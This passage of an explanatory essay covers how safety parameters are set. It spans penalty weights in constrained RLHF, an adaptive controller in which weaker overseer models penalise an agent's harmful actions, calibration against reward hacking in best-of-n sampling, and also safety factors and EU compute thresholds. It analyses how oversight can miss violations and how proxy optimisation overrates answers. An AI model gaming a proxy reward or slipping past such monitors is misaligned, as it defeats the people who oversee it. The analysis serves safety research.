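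Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that this procedure guarantees the limit only on average over the course of training, and that the moving multiplier makes training unstable. The first point matters because a company releases a single model, not the average of all the models along the way. Pandit and colleagues also criticise the harm scores, and the limit controls harm only as well as those scores measure it. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock and is told that this isn't realistic without a lockpick. Safe RLHF's harm model gave that harmless answer 0.80, which counts as unsafe.

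Their alternative is a fixed weight, λ, that applies only to the amount by which average harm exceeds the limit. To keep that excess below ε, their theorem requires λ to be at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and the tolerated excess is 0.01, λ has to be at least 1,000. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use what they call a "fixed moderate λ" and don't calculate the largest reward. They support the choice by testing several values, which is reasonable, but it makes λ a free parameter again.

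### Raising the weight after each violation

The weight can also keep changing after training, while the system is in use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, designed a rule of this kind for an agent that acts in many steps. It builds on attainable utility preservation, a side-effect penalty that normally has a fixed weight. At each step:

1. The agent lists its possible actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a safe default, such as doing nothing.
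2. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, also score each action. The penalty on an action is the total difference between its scores and the default's scores.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ × penalty.
4. Someone or something checks the result and reports a loss, from 0 for no violation to 1 for a full violation.
5. The controller sets the new λ to the old λ + step size × (loss − target).

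With a step size of 0.1 and a target violation rate of 5%, a violation raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and a safe step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. It therefore takes 19 safe steps to undo one violation, so λ stays level overall when one step in 20, or 5%, is a violation.

The guarantee follows almost directly from this arithmetic. After T steps, the total change in λ equals step size × T × (average loss − target). So if λ hasn't moved far, the average loss must be close to the target. And λ can't rise indefinitely, because above some level λ_max the agent always takes the default, which causes no loss, and λ falls again. Putting these together gives

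average loss ≤ target + (λ_max − λ_start + step size) / (step size × T)

If λ starts at 0 and λ_max is 1, the settings above give a bound of 16% after 100 steps, 6.1% after 1,000 and 5.1% after 10,000. The early steps can be that bad. Overman and Bayati describe an agent that faces the same tempting, harmful option every time. With these numbers, it would take that option 11 times in a row before λ was high enough to stop it.

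The result holds however situations arise, even if an adversary chooses them. It requires the default to be harmless in every situation. For every other action, at least one overseer must also give a different score than it gives the default, because λ has no effect on an action with a penalty of zero. If the overseers score a harmful action almost the same as the default, λ_max is very large and the early period is correspondingly long.

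Finally, the controller has to learn about the violations. Delayed reports and random errors that cancel out add only a term that shrinks over time. Consistent errors are worse, because if the checker misses half of all violations, the controller can hold the reported rate at 5% while the real rate is 10%.

Overman and Bayati tested the rule on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that score players for achieving goals and label unethical actions such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each with its own concern, such as honesty or fairness. Separate calls to Sonnet counted the violations. The default was whichever action had the fewest, and only violations beyond that minimum counted as a loss. These are the averages for one game over 10 runs of 100 steps:

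| Setting | Violations | Highest λ | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the default | 0.0% | – | 35.0 |
| target 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| target 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| target 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| no penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

The violation rates are close to the targets, as the theory predicts. With a target of 15%, the agent earned about as much as the unconstrained agent while committing roughly 40% fewer violations. The rewards had standard deviations of 7 to 13 points, so the smaller differences between rows may be noise.

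The violation rate would have ended up near the target even if the overseers had scored actions at random, because λ would have risen until the agent took the default often enough. Hitting the target is therefore not evidence that the overseers were any good. Random scoring would have lowered the reward, so the reward in the last column is the better test of the penalty. A comparison with random overseers would have made that test stronger.

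A long safe period can also cause trouble later. After 1,000 safe steps, λ has fallen by 5. If it started at 0, it is now −5, and the agent gets a bonus for actions that the overseers score differently from the default. It would take 53 violations to bring λ back to zero, and the violation rate over the whole period would still be 5%. Keeping λ at or above zero, as Overman and Bayati do in another experiment, prevents this without weakening the guarantee.

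### Fitting the setting once to true rewards

A team that can get true rewards for a sample of answers can use them to calculate the best setting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) does this for methods that choose among finished answers without further training. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Raising n, like lowering a penalty weight, increases the proxy reward and moves the output further from what the model would normally write.

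The top-scoring answer is often one that the proxy overrates, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Suppose an answer's true value equals its percentile on the proxy, so that an answer at the 80th percentile is worth 0.8, except that the top 5% are worthless. If we sample n answers and pick the one with the highest proxy score, its expected true value is n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n + 1). This rises from 0.45 at n = 1 to a peak of 0.62 at n = 4, then falls to 0.07 at n = 50.

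The HedgeTune algorithm takes a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards and converts the proxy rewards to percentiles. It then finds the setting at which the expected true reward stops rising. For n in best-of-n, it solves for the point where the slope is zero and rounds to a whole number.

The condition is easier to interpret in soft best-of-n, where the system picks one of the n answers at random but favours those with high proxy rewards. A sharpness setting controls how strongly it favours them. HedgeTune looks for the sharpness at which the covariance between true reward and proxy percentile is zero among the answers the system picks. If the covariance is positive, higher-scoring answers still tend to be better, so more sharpness helps. If it is negative, the sharpness is already too high.

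With many answers to choose from, soft best-of-n approximates training with a KL penalty, where β is 1 divided by the sharpness. The same condition therefore identifies the best β, using the proxy reward itself instead of its percentile. In the three-answer example, the covariance is 0.15 at β = 4, −0.01 at β = 2 and −1.8 at β = 1, so it crosses zero very close to the best β. A team could find this value without training any models, by reweighting a labelled sample of the untrained model's answers that is large enough to include some falsehoods.

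HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the curve of true reward has at most one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it doesn't always hold under those conditions. For example, if the answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 1% are good, and the rest are bad, best-of-n returns a good answer 41% of the time at n = 1, 63% at n = 3, 29% at n = 25 and 87% at n = 200. An algorithm that stops at the first peak would choose n = 3. The theorem does hold if the true reward rises with the percentile and then falls, which is the usual picture of reward hacking. Even a single turning point can be a minimum, so a team should check that it has found a maximum.

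The researchers first tested the method on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a proxy deliberately made wrong for the highest-scoring answers. When the proxy was wrong for only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the calibrated sharpness earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They then used a larger reward model as the true reward and trained small ones to imitate it, in some cases with a quarter of the training labels wrong. These tests used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where reward hacking occurred, calibration found the peak in true reward. Where the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best sharpness was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

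Khalaf and colleagues describe the need for true rewards as a main limitation. They suggest getting them from a language model judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every answer. Either would be a better proxy but still a proxy, so its errors would carry over into the calibrated setting.

### What someone still has to choose

These methods do remove one source of arbitrariness, the conversion of units. If a team multiplies the proxy reward by 10, σ and the derived λ also grow tenfold and the policy stays the same. HedgeTune's percentiles don't change. A controller reaches the new λ automatically but takes longer. With usefulness scores ten times as large, λ_max in the earlier example would be 10 instead of 1, and the bound after 1,000 steps would be 15.1% instead of 6.1%. So the step size still depends on the units, although the target doesn't.

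Deriving or calibrating the weight removes only part of the choice and moves the rest to other inputs. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constrained training shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. Their own formula has the same problem, because r depends on which base policy the team starts from and whose judgement counts as the true reward. Overman and Bayati's rule needs a target rate, a default action, a set of overseers and a way to detect violations, and HedgeTune needs a source of true rewards.

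Moving the choice can still be worthwhile. Few people could say whether λ = 0.82 is reasonable, but many could argue about whether an agent should be allowed one avoidable violation in 20 steps. An outsider can also check whether the system met that target. A correlation is less intuitive, but it is a factual claim that anyone with enough labelled data can test.

The default action needs the same scrutiny. In a text game, some available action always has the fewest violations, but a self-driving car has no such guarantee, since stopping in a fast lane can be more dangerous than continuing. If the default causes harm 2% of the time and every alternative is at least as risky, no λ can bring the rate down to 1%. A controller with that target would raise λ indefinitely.

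All the methods need information about the true reward. The formula needs it before training, HedgeTune before release and the controller throughout use. The right method therefore depends partly on when a team can get that information. A company that can have people review several thousand answers could use HedgeTune, whereas one that learns about problems only from customer complaints might do better with a controller.

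All of these methods have difficulty with rare disasters. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a rule for controlling long-run rates is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, and they recommend also monitoring individual actions. With a target of one disaster in 10,000 steps, the controller would lower λ slightly after every safe step and raise it only after a disaster. The formula and HedgeTune have a similar weakness, because a failure that doesn't appear in the labelled sample has no effect on r or on the calibrated setting.

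## When is the number a value judgement or a deliberate margin?

Some free parameters are choices rather than estimates. If a team decides to tolerate violations in 5% of an agent's steps, that figure may be a bad choice, but it can't be overfitted, because no measurement could show that the real figure was 4%. The same is true of the weight that trades one good against another, the safety factor an engineer adds to cover unknown failures, and the threshold a regulator picks to decide who has to follow a rule, though each needs its own kind of defence.

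### Weights that express values

Suppose the courier firm's manager decides that one broken parcel cancels five deliveries. If the firm bears the cost of breakages, that is the manager's choice. But if drivers speed to deliver more parcels and sometimes hit cyclists, the manager has no right to decide alone how many deliveries an injury cancels, because the cyclists bear the harm and never agreed to it. Someone who answers to them, such as a legislature, has a better claim to make that decision. An AI company is in a similar position when it decides how much risk of a catastrophic cyberattack to accept.

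Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed the policies that 12 companies had published for managing catastrophic risks. They argue that a company should state its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. A company that doesn't state one still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders find an implicit tolerance hard to dispute. A stated tolerance also makes later weakening visible. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their tolerance. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), all five companies rated scored 0% on the process for setting one.

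Safety ratings contain value judgements too. Stelling and colleagues scored each company on 65 criteria, weighted each criterion by how important they judged it to be, and gave each of the four groups of criteria 25% of the total. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Anthropic owes its lead largely to risk governance, where it scored 49% against OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other three groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first.

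Neither weighting is wrong in the way a measurement can be. Better data might show how much an internal audit reduces risk, but not which harms matter most.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) leaves more to discretion. Seven expert reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so that reviewers could emphasise what they thought most critical. It then averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, and averaged those domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

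A plain average is also a choice of weights. If a reviewer treats the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four on existential safety counts for 1/24 of the total, and each of the ten on information sharing for only 1/60. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose weights and keeping the grades consistent. It keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't recompute the result with different weights. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, publish their weights, scores and reasons.

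Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI Lab Watch scorecard, wrote in the discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than nothing. One reader asked what a score of 37% meant. That is a fair question about any index, and Stelling and colleagues partly answer it by describing in words what earns 25%, 50% or 75% on a criterion.

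To defend a value weight, its author should say whose values it expresses, show that the people who bear the harm had some say, and publish it in a form that others can change. Setting the weight before seeing the results also helps, because a rater who adjusts the weights until a favoured company comes top can fairly be accused of overfitting.

### Safety factors

An engineer expects at most about 10 tonnes of parcels on the courier firm's loading platform. With a safety factor of 2, the engineer makes it strong enough for 20. The extra 10 tonnes are a margin for weak steel, a miscalculation or a use that nobody thought of, rather than a forecast that someone will double the load.

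Critics of this method point out that you can't judge how safe the platform is from a factor of 2. Suppose the load and the strength both follow bell curves, with an average load of 10 tonnes and an average strength of 20. If the standard deviation is 1.5 tonnes for the load and 2 for the strength, the gap between them averages 10 tonnes with a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. The platform fails if the gap falls at least four standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about 1 in 30,000. If the load's standard deviation is 3 tonnes instead, the probability rises to about 1 in 360, even though the safety factor is still 2.

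The alternative is to choose an acceptable probability of failure and work back to the strength. Engineers call the general approach probabilistic risk assessment. Doorn and Hansson's *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (2011) says it is increasingly replacing safety factors, but they think the two methods complement each other. Explicit probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, but most applications involve too much uncertainty to calculate an objective probability of failure. They argue that safety factors remain indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

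For example, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the builder of the loading platform used the wrong steel and halved the platform's strength. The average strength would then equal the average load, and the platform would fail half the time. That adds 1 in 2,000 to the probability of failure, about 16 times the original 1 in 30,000. The original calculation was correct for the risks it included, but it left out the main one, and the 1 in 1,000 figure is a guess.

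A safety factor of 3 would mostly make up for using the wrong steel, but not for leaving out bolts. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing about European structural codes, warned that too much emphasis on safety factors disguises the real risk, which comes from gross errors in design or construction. In their view, adjusting the factors mainly affects cost and serviceability. The money spent on a larger factor might be better spent on inspection.

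Engineers often combine the two approaches. They apply separate factors to the load and the strength, and the committees that write building codes can choose those factors to meet a target reliability. Vrouwenvelder's *Reliability based structural design* describes such "semi-probabilistic" simplifications as daily practice. The target still needs a justification. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* notes that two codes can be about equally justifiable yet imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude.

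A good defence of a safety factor includes the failures it should cover, some reason to think they are roughly that size, and a comparison of the drawbacks of a larger margin with the harm from failure. "We have always used 2" is a weak defence on its own, but a long record that includes some failures can make it a decent one.

### Compute thresholds in law

A legal threshold has to sort cases into two groups, and some cases near the line will always look wrongly sorted. The European Union's AI Act bases one such threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to match the most advanced models, and therefore to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks,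 report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

The US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, also uses 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler say the European and American figures differ because they had different targets. In 2024, the EU figure covered models at the frontier, while the American one probably covered no existing model and was meant for future ones. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) likewise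 think that the drafters probably chose 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models of the time; nobody had found that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ operations.

The reasons for using compute are mostly practical. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and because it rises with cost, a compute threshold mostly exempts small firms. Compute also correlates loosely with capability. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but they come later and take more work. Heim and Koessler therefore defend the threshold only as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and they think the results of that examination should determine the safeguards.

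The Act allows errors in either direction to be corrected. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk. Under *Recital 111*, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

CERRE (2025), a paper on the Act's technological neutrality, objects that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Erben and colleagues give one reason, which is that recent reasoning models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which isn't part of training. Heim and Koessler had already replied to a similar criticism that a filter can be useful without accurately measuring risk. Their reply is reasonable as long as someone has time to examine the models the filter catches. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated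 regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany also wanted it higher, but to ease the burden on their own companies.

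Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, while the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. After three years, a threshold meant to catch the same capability should fall from 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁴. One meant to follow the frontier should rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶, 512 times as high as the other. Data on algorithms and training runs can't show which purpose to choose. Heim and Koessler read the Act as following the frontier, since it defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model that could help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after a better one appears, unless society has adapted in the meantime.

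A regulator defending a threshold should therefore state its purpose first. It should then show how many models the threshold catches, how many its staff can examine, and the consequences of including a harmless model or missing a dangerous one. It should also say how often it will review the threshold, which Erben and colleagues suggest doing twice a year. The difference between 1 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ hardly matters by comparison.

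### How often to repeat dangerous-capability tests

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes companies' commitments to test whether their models are approaching capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A company has to decide how often to test and how far below the dangerous level to set the warning threshold.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these documents. Neither four nor six is an estimate of a natural quantity, but the safety buffer must be large enough to cover the progress made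 between tests.

Suppose a company tests its models after every fourfold increase in compute and sets its alarm at the level a model reaches with one-sixth of the compute of a dangerous model. A model that only just passes can grow almost fourfold before its next test. That leaves a factor of 1.5 in the sixfold buffer for everything else, including better ways of using a model after its main training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can help as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. If a fivefold improvement arrived between two tests, the buffer would have to be 4 × 5 = 20. For the same reason, they suggest that regulators could set a legal threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would.

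This combines a safety factor with a threshold, so a company needs to defend both. It should explain which surprises the buffer covers. It should also say what it will do when a model enters the buffer, because even a large buffer gives no protection if the company can move the threshold after a model reaches it. Many companies are weak on this second point. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as models approached danger thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final version, from August 2025, removed them.

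### When a margin hides ignorance that someone could reduce

The loading platform's owner may be uncertain about the load because nobody has weighed the parcels. Suppose weighing them would reduce the standard deviation from 3 tonnes to 1.5. A safety factor of 2 would then bring the failure probability down to 1 in 30,000. Without weighing them, the engineer would need a factor of about 2.6 to reach the same probability, and the firm would be paying for about 6 tonnes of extra strength because nobody had weighed the parcels.

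For any margin, it is useful to ask which measurement would justify a smaller one, and whether making that measurement would take fewer resources than keeping the margin. A good safety record isn't enough to answer this. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes that most structures never collapse, so engineers generally don't know a structure's real reserve of strength. One would expect fifty years without a collapse both from a safety factor of 2 that is just adequate and from a factor of 5 that wastes most of the steel.

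Some of the ignorance behind AI thresholds looks reducible in this way. Developers could narrow the range of 5 to 20 by applying new post-training techniques to old models and measuring the gains. Most researchers can't afford ablation studies, which remove one improvement at a time to measure its contribution, so Erben and colleagues raise the possibility of public funding. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a capability measure that combines many benchmark results, so that regulators would depend less on compute.

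Other uncertainties, such as what a determined attacker will try next year, will probably still need a margin after every practical measurement has been made. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" in the AI Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about the models the Act covers. That is acceptable in the first version of a law, but harder to defend if the number stays the same while the evidence improves. Companies could help by publishing the reasoning behind their own thresholds. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had published probability or severity scores for the risks it identified, so outsiders can't tell how much of a company's threshold is caution and how much is guesswork.

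## How much does a good fit support a heuristic whose parameter was fitted?

A heuristic with a tuned parameter usually matches the observations it was tuned on, because somebody adjusted the parameter until it did. The match can still be evidence for the heuristic, as long as some possible results would not have fit at any setting of the parameter. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how to apply this idea, especially about whether the same data can both set a parameter and support the model that contains it.

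### Four parameters and an elephant

In the spring of 1953, the physicist Freeman Dyson went to Chicago to show Enrico Fermi his Cornell group's calculations of how particles called mesons scatter off protons. The results agreed pretty well with Fermi's measurements, but Dyson (2004) recalled that Fermi hardly glanced at the graphs. Fermi said that a calculation needs either a clear physical picture of the process or a precise and self-consistent mathematical formalism, and that Dyson had neither. The forces were so strong that the calculation didn't converge, so to get an answer the group had cut it off in ways that neither physics nor mathematics justified.

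Dyson asked whether the agreement with the measurements mattered. Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters the calculation used, and Dyson said four. Fermi then quoted the mathematician John von Neumann, who used to say "with four parameters I can fit an elephant" and add that with a fifth he could make it wiggle its trunk. In a spoken account recorded by Web of Stories, Dyson recalls Fermi adding that the numerical agreement was therefore not very impressive. The group finished its paper so that the students would have a publication, and moved on to other work.

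Fermi was right, for a reason nobody knew at the time. Mesons and protons are made of quarks, which physicists proposed only in 1964, ten years after Fermi's death. Dyson wrote that no theory of the strong force could have been adequate without quarks, and that Fermi's intuition had saved the group, since the agreement between theory and experiment gave no sign of a problem. The theory lacked this mechanism, but its four adjustable numbers let it match the measurements anyway.

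A few years earlier, similar calculations for atoms had agreed very closely with experiment. The theory behind them, quantum electrodynamics, also contains numbers that physicists have to measure, such as the 1/137 in the first section. But the same 1/137 has to work for every atomic process, so a physicist who sets it using one experiment can't adjust it for the next.

### Why counting parameters misleads

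Fermi's question suggests that a model with fewer parameters deserves more trust. Yet a single parameter can fit any finite list of data if it has enough digits. Suppose the courier firm records the share of its drivers who break nothing on three successive days as 0.52, 0.71 and 0.60. Writing the digits one after another gives

α = 0.527160

The "model" computes the share on day k, counting from zero, by multiplying α by 100^k and dropping everything before the decimal point. For the first three days this gives 0.527160, 0.7160 and 0.60, all within 0.01 of the data. For the fourth day it gives zero, because α has no digits left.

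Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, does the same with binary digits and a smooth formula:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) × arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a data point in the list, and τ is the number of binary digits kept for each point. With suitable values of α, the formula draws animals or reproduces a recording of a man saying "Hello world". α is always just the data written in another form, so a thousand data points at eight binary digits each require an α about 2,400 decimal digits long. Boué also fitted 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index, using about 230 digits. After the 95th day, the formula produces random values within the range of the earlier prices. *spfit*, a program based on Boué's paper, fits a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide with one parameter of more than 1,600 digits.

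A penalty weight of 3.71 has only three digits, so it can encode little about the test scenarios. The flexibility of a safety heuristic usually comes from other choices. Suppose a designer of a side-effect penalty tries three baselines, four distance measures and six values of the penalty weight λ, which makes 72 versions, and tests each in six scenarios. Suppose also that the approach is worthless, so each version has a one-half probability of passing each scenario. Each version then has a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six. If the versions pass or fail independently, there is a 68% chance that at least one of the 72 does. Real versions resemble each other, which lowers that figure, but a reader who sees only the winning version and its λ can't correct for the others that were tried.

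The parameter count can also make a model look worse than it is. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), describe a pattern called double descent, in which adding parameters first makes predictions worse and then makes them better again. In their example, the data come from a cubic curve, and fitted polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict well, while one of degree 20 predicts badly. At degree 1,000, many curves pass through the data, and the fitting procedure may favour the smooth ones. *What is overfitting* (2021) points out that results like this are puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to generalise better.

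Dubova and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a model can be simple. It can have few components, such as causes or variables, or it can fit few patterns of data, which they call parsimony by constraints. Whether a good fit is evidence for a model depends on its constraints. Quantum electrodynamics has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is simple only in the second sense. Boué's formula has one parameter but can fit any pattern of data, so a good fit is not evidence for it.

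### What the theory could not have fitted

The psychologists Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), argued that close fits often make theories with free parameters more credible, but shouldn't. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how likely those results were beforehand, and how firmly the data rule them out.

Suppose someone at the courier firm proposes that breakages are proportional to load, so that breakages = k × parcels, where k is a free parameter. Drivers who carry 50 parcels break an average of 2 per shift, and those who carry 100 break 4. With k = 0.04, the theory fits both averages. It could easily have failed, since no k would fit an average of 2 at both loads. If the theory were instead breakages = k × parcels^p, with p also free, the same data would not support it, because some combination of k and p fits any two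 positive averages exactly.

The data also have to be precise enough to exclude the alternatives. If breakages are independent accidents and average 4 per shift, the number per shift has a standard deviation of 2, so a single shift with 4 breakages is compatible with a true average of 2. An average of 4 over 100 shifts has a standard error of 0.2, which rules out a true average of 2.

Finally, an average of 2 breakages at both loads must have been a realistic possibility, as it was if breakages might have depended on the roads instead of the load. But if every rival theory also predicted that twice as many parcels would lead to twice as many breakages, that result is no reason to prefer this theory.

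Calculating a model's flexibility isn't a reliable substitute for this last judgement. In 2015, Veksler, Myers and Gluck proposed measuring flexibility as the proportion of all possible data patterns that a model can predict, and using it to gauge how persuasive a fit is. *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit* (Evans, Howard and colleagues, 2017) showed that the measure isn't reliable for that purpose. For example, the theory that drivers break between 0 and 10% of their parcels excludes nine-tenths of the possible range, yet any result that a courier firm was likely to see would be consistent with it.

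Roberts and Pashler found no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work on planetary orbits. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler called the three examples from outside psychology good practice, because it was clear how each theory constrained the outcomes, and they found flaws in the three from psychology. Kepler's ellipse, for example, has an adjustable size and shape, but years of observations of Mars might well have fitted no ellipse. The reply makes the historical claim hard to refute, since any fit that led to progress can be counted as more than a fit. But their advice about what to report doesn't depend on that claim.

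Safety research also has fits that could not have failed. In Overman and Bayati's tests, for example, the violation rate matched its target, but it would have done so even with random overseers.

### Can data that set a parameter also support the model?

Double counting means setting a model's parameter with some data and then citing the same data as evidence for the model. Its opponents require use-novelty, which Werndl (2016), in *Calibration and Confirmation in Geophysical Models*, defines as the condition that data can confirm a model only if nobody has already used them. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, cites Zahar and Worrall among the philosophers who adopted use as the test in the 1970s and 1980s. Earlier writers had often asked whether the data came after the hypothesis.

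The argument for use-novelty goes roughly like this:

1. A modeller picks the parameter value that makes the model match the data.
2. The model would therefore have matched the data whatever they had been.
3. A match that could not have failed is no evidence that the model is right.
4. So data that helped to set the parameter can't support the model.

Step 2 holds when the parameter can be set to match any result. If the courier firm sets k from the 50-parcel average alone, matching that average is no evidence for the heuristic. But if it chooses the k that best fits both averages, both have helped to set k, and yet there might have been no k that fit them both. So the argument only rules out counting the part of the agreement that the parameter could have produced by itself.

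People's reactions to dishonesty seem to favour use-novelty. *State of the field*, a survey of this debate, considers a scientist who pretends to have predicted a result she already had. Most people would say she was cheating. A natural explanation is that real predictions give a theory more support, but people might instead be objecting to her hiding how she arrived at the theory.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), develop this second explanation. They suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a defective method only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. Their reasoning can be put in four steps:

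1. A scientist who adjusts a theory until it fits everything may have fitted the noise, and outsiders often can't tell.
2. Such a theory tends to predict new data badly.
3. A successful prediction is therefore evidence that the scientist didn't overfit.
4. An outsider who already knows that the scientist took precautions learns less from the prediction.

*The Material Theory of Induction* illustrates the danger of overfitting with a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. The hypothesis that it comes at about 12:00 is off by up to four minutes, while the hypothesis that it cycles through those three times fits perfectly. Only the second hypothesis is silly, because it overfits. Use-novelty can't explain the difference, since both hypotheses use all the data.

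This account works best when noise is the main problem, which it wasn't in Dyson's case. The meson theory was wrong because it left out quarks, and handling noise more carefully would not have revealed them. The same limit applies to information criteria, which penalise a model for extra parameters. *The Material Theory of Induction* emphasises that the best-known of them assumes that the true system is one of the possibilities the model allows. A team can therefore use it to guard against overfitting and still miss a mechanism. New data will reveal the omission only if they come from conditions where the mechanism behaves differently.

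### The Bayesian case for double counting

Steele and Werndl, in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013), go further and argue that double counting can be entirely proper. They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence:

1. A model with a free parameter is a collection of specific hypotheses, one for each value.
2. Data raise or lower the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted them.
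3. The shift of probability within the collection is calibration, and the change in the collection's total is confirmation.
4. One calculation produces both, so no evidence counts twice.

Werndl, in *Evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, compares two simple models, in which a quantity y grows with time t as either y = mt or y = nt². Some numbers show how this works. Suppose m and n can each be 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability, and that readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The instrument reads 2 at t = 1 and 4 at t = 2. The last column gives the probability density of those readings under each hypothesis, relative to a perfect match:

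| Hypothesis | Predicted readings | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.00005 |
| m = 2 | 2 and 4 | 1 |
| m = 3 | 3 and 6 | 0.00005 |
| n = 1 | 1 and 4 | 0.14 |
| n = 2 | 2 and 8 | almost 0 |
| n = 3 | 3 and 12 | almost 0 |

The average is 0.333 for the first model and 0.045 for the second. If the two models started out equally probable, the two readings raise the probability of the first to 88%. Within that model, they also raise the probability of m = 2 from one third to more than 99.9%, so the same readings both set the parameter and support the model.

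Averaging also penalizes excessive flexibility. Suppose a third model allows the readings to be any pair of whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally likely. One of its 100 hypotheses fits perfectly, but most of the others fit very badly, so the average is 0.016. That is about a twentieth of the first model's average, even though the two models' best fits are equally good. The calculation therefore accounts for what a theory could not have fitted, which is what Roberts and Pashler asked about.

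The method depends on honest starting probabilities. Someone who looks at the readings and then claims to have expected m to be 2 all along gets an average of 1 instead of 0.333, which triples the apparent support. For many penalty weights, nobody had a definite range in mind before the first experiments, and it's hard to reconstruct one fairly afterwards. The 88% probability also holds only if one of the two models is right, and the data might favour mt over nt² when neither is.

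### Compensating errors in climate models

Climate models are the main test case in this dispute. They divide the atmosphere and oceans into cells too large to show individual clouds, so modellers represent features like these with simplified formulas and tune the parameters. One uncertain quantity is the cooling effect of aerosols, small airborne particles such as those from burning coal.

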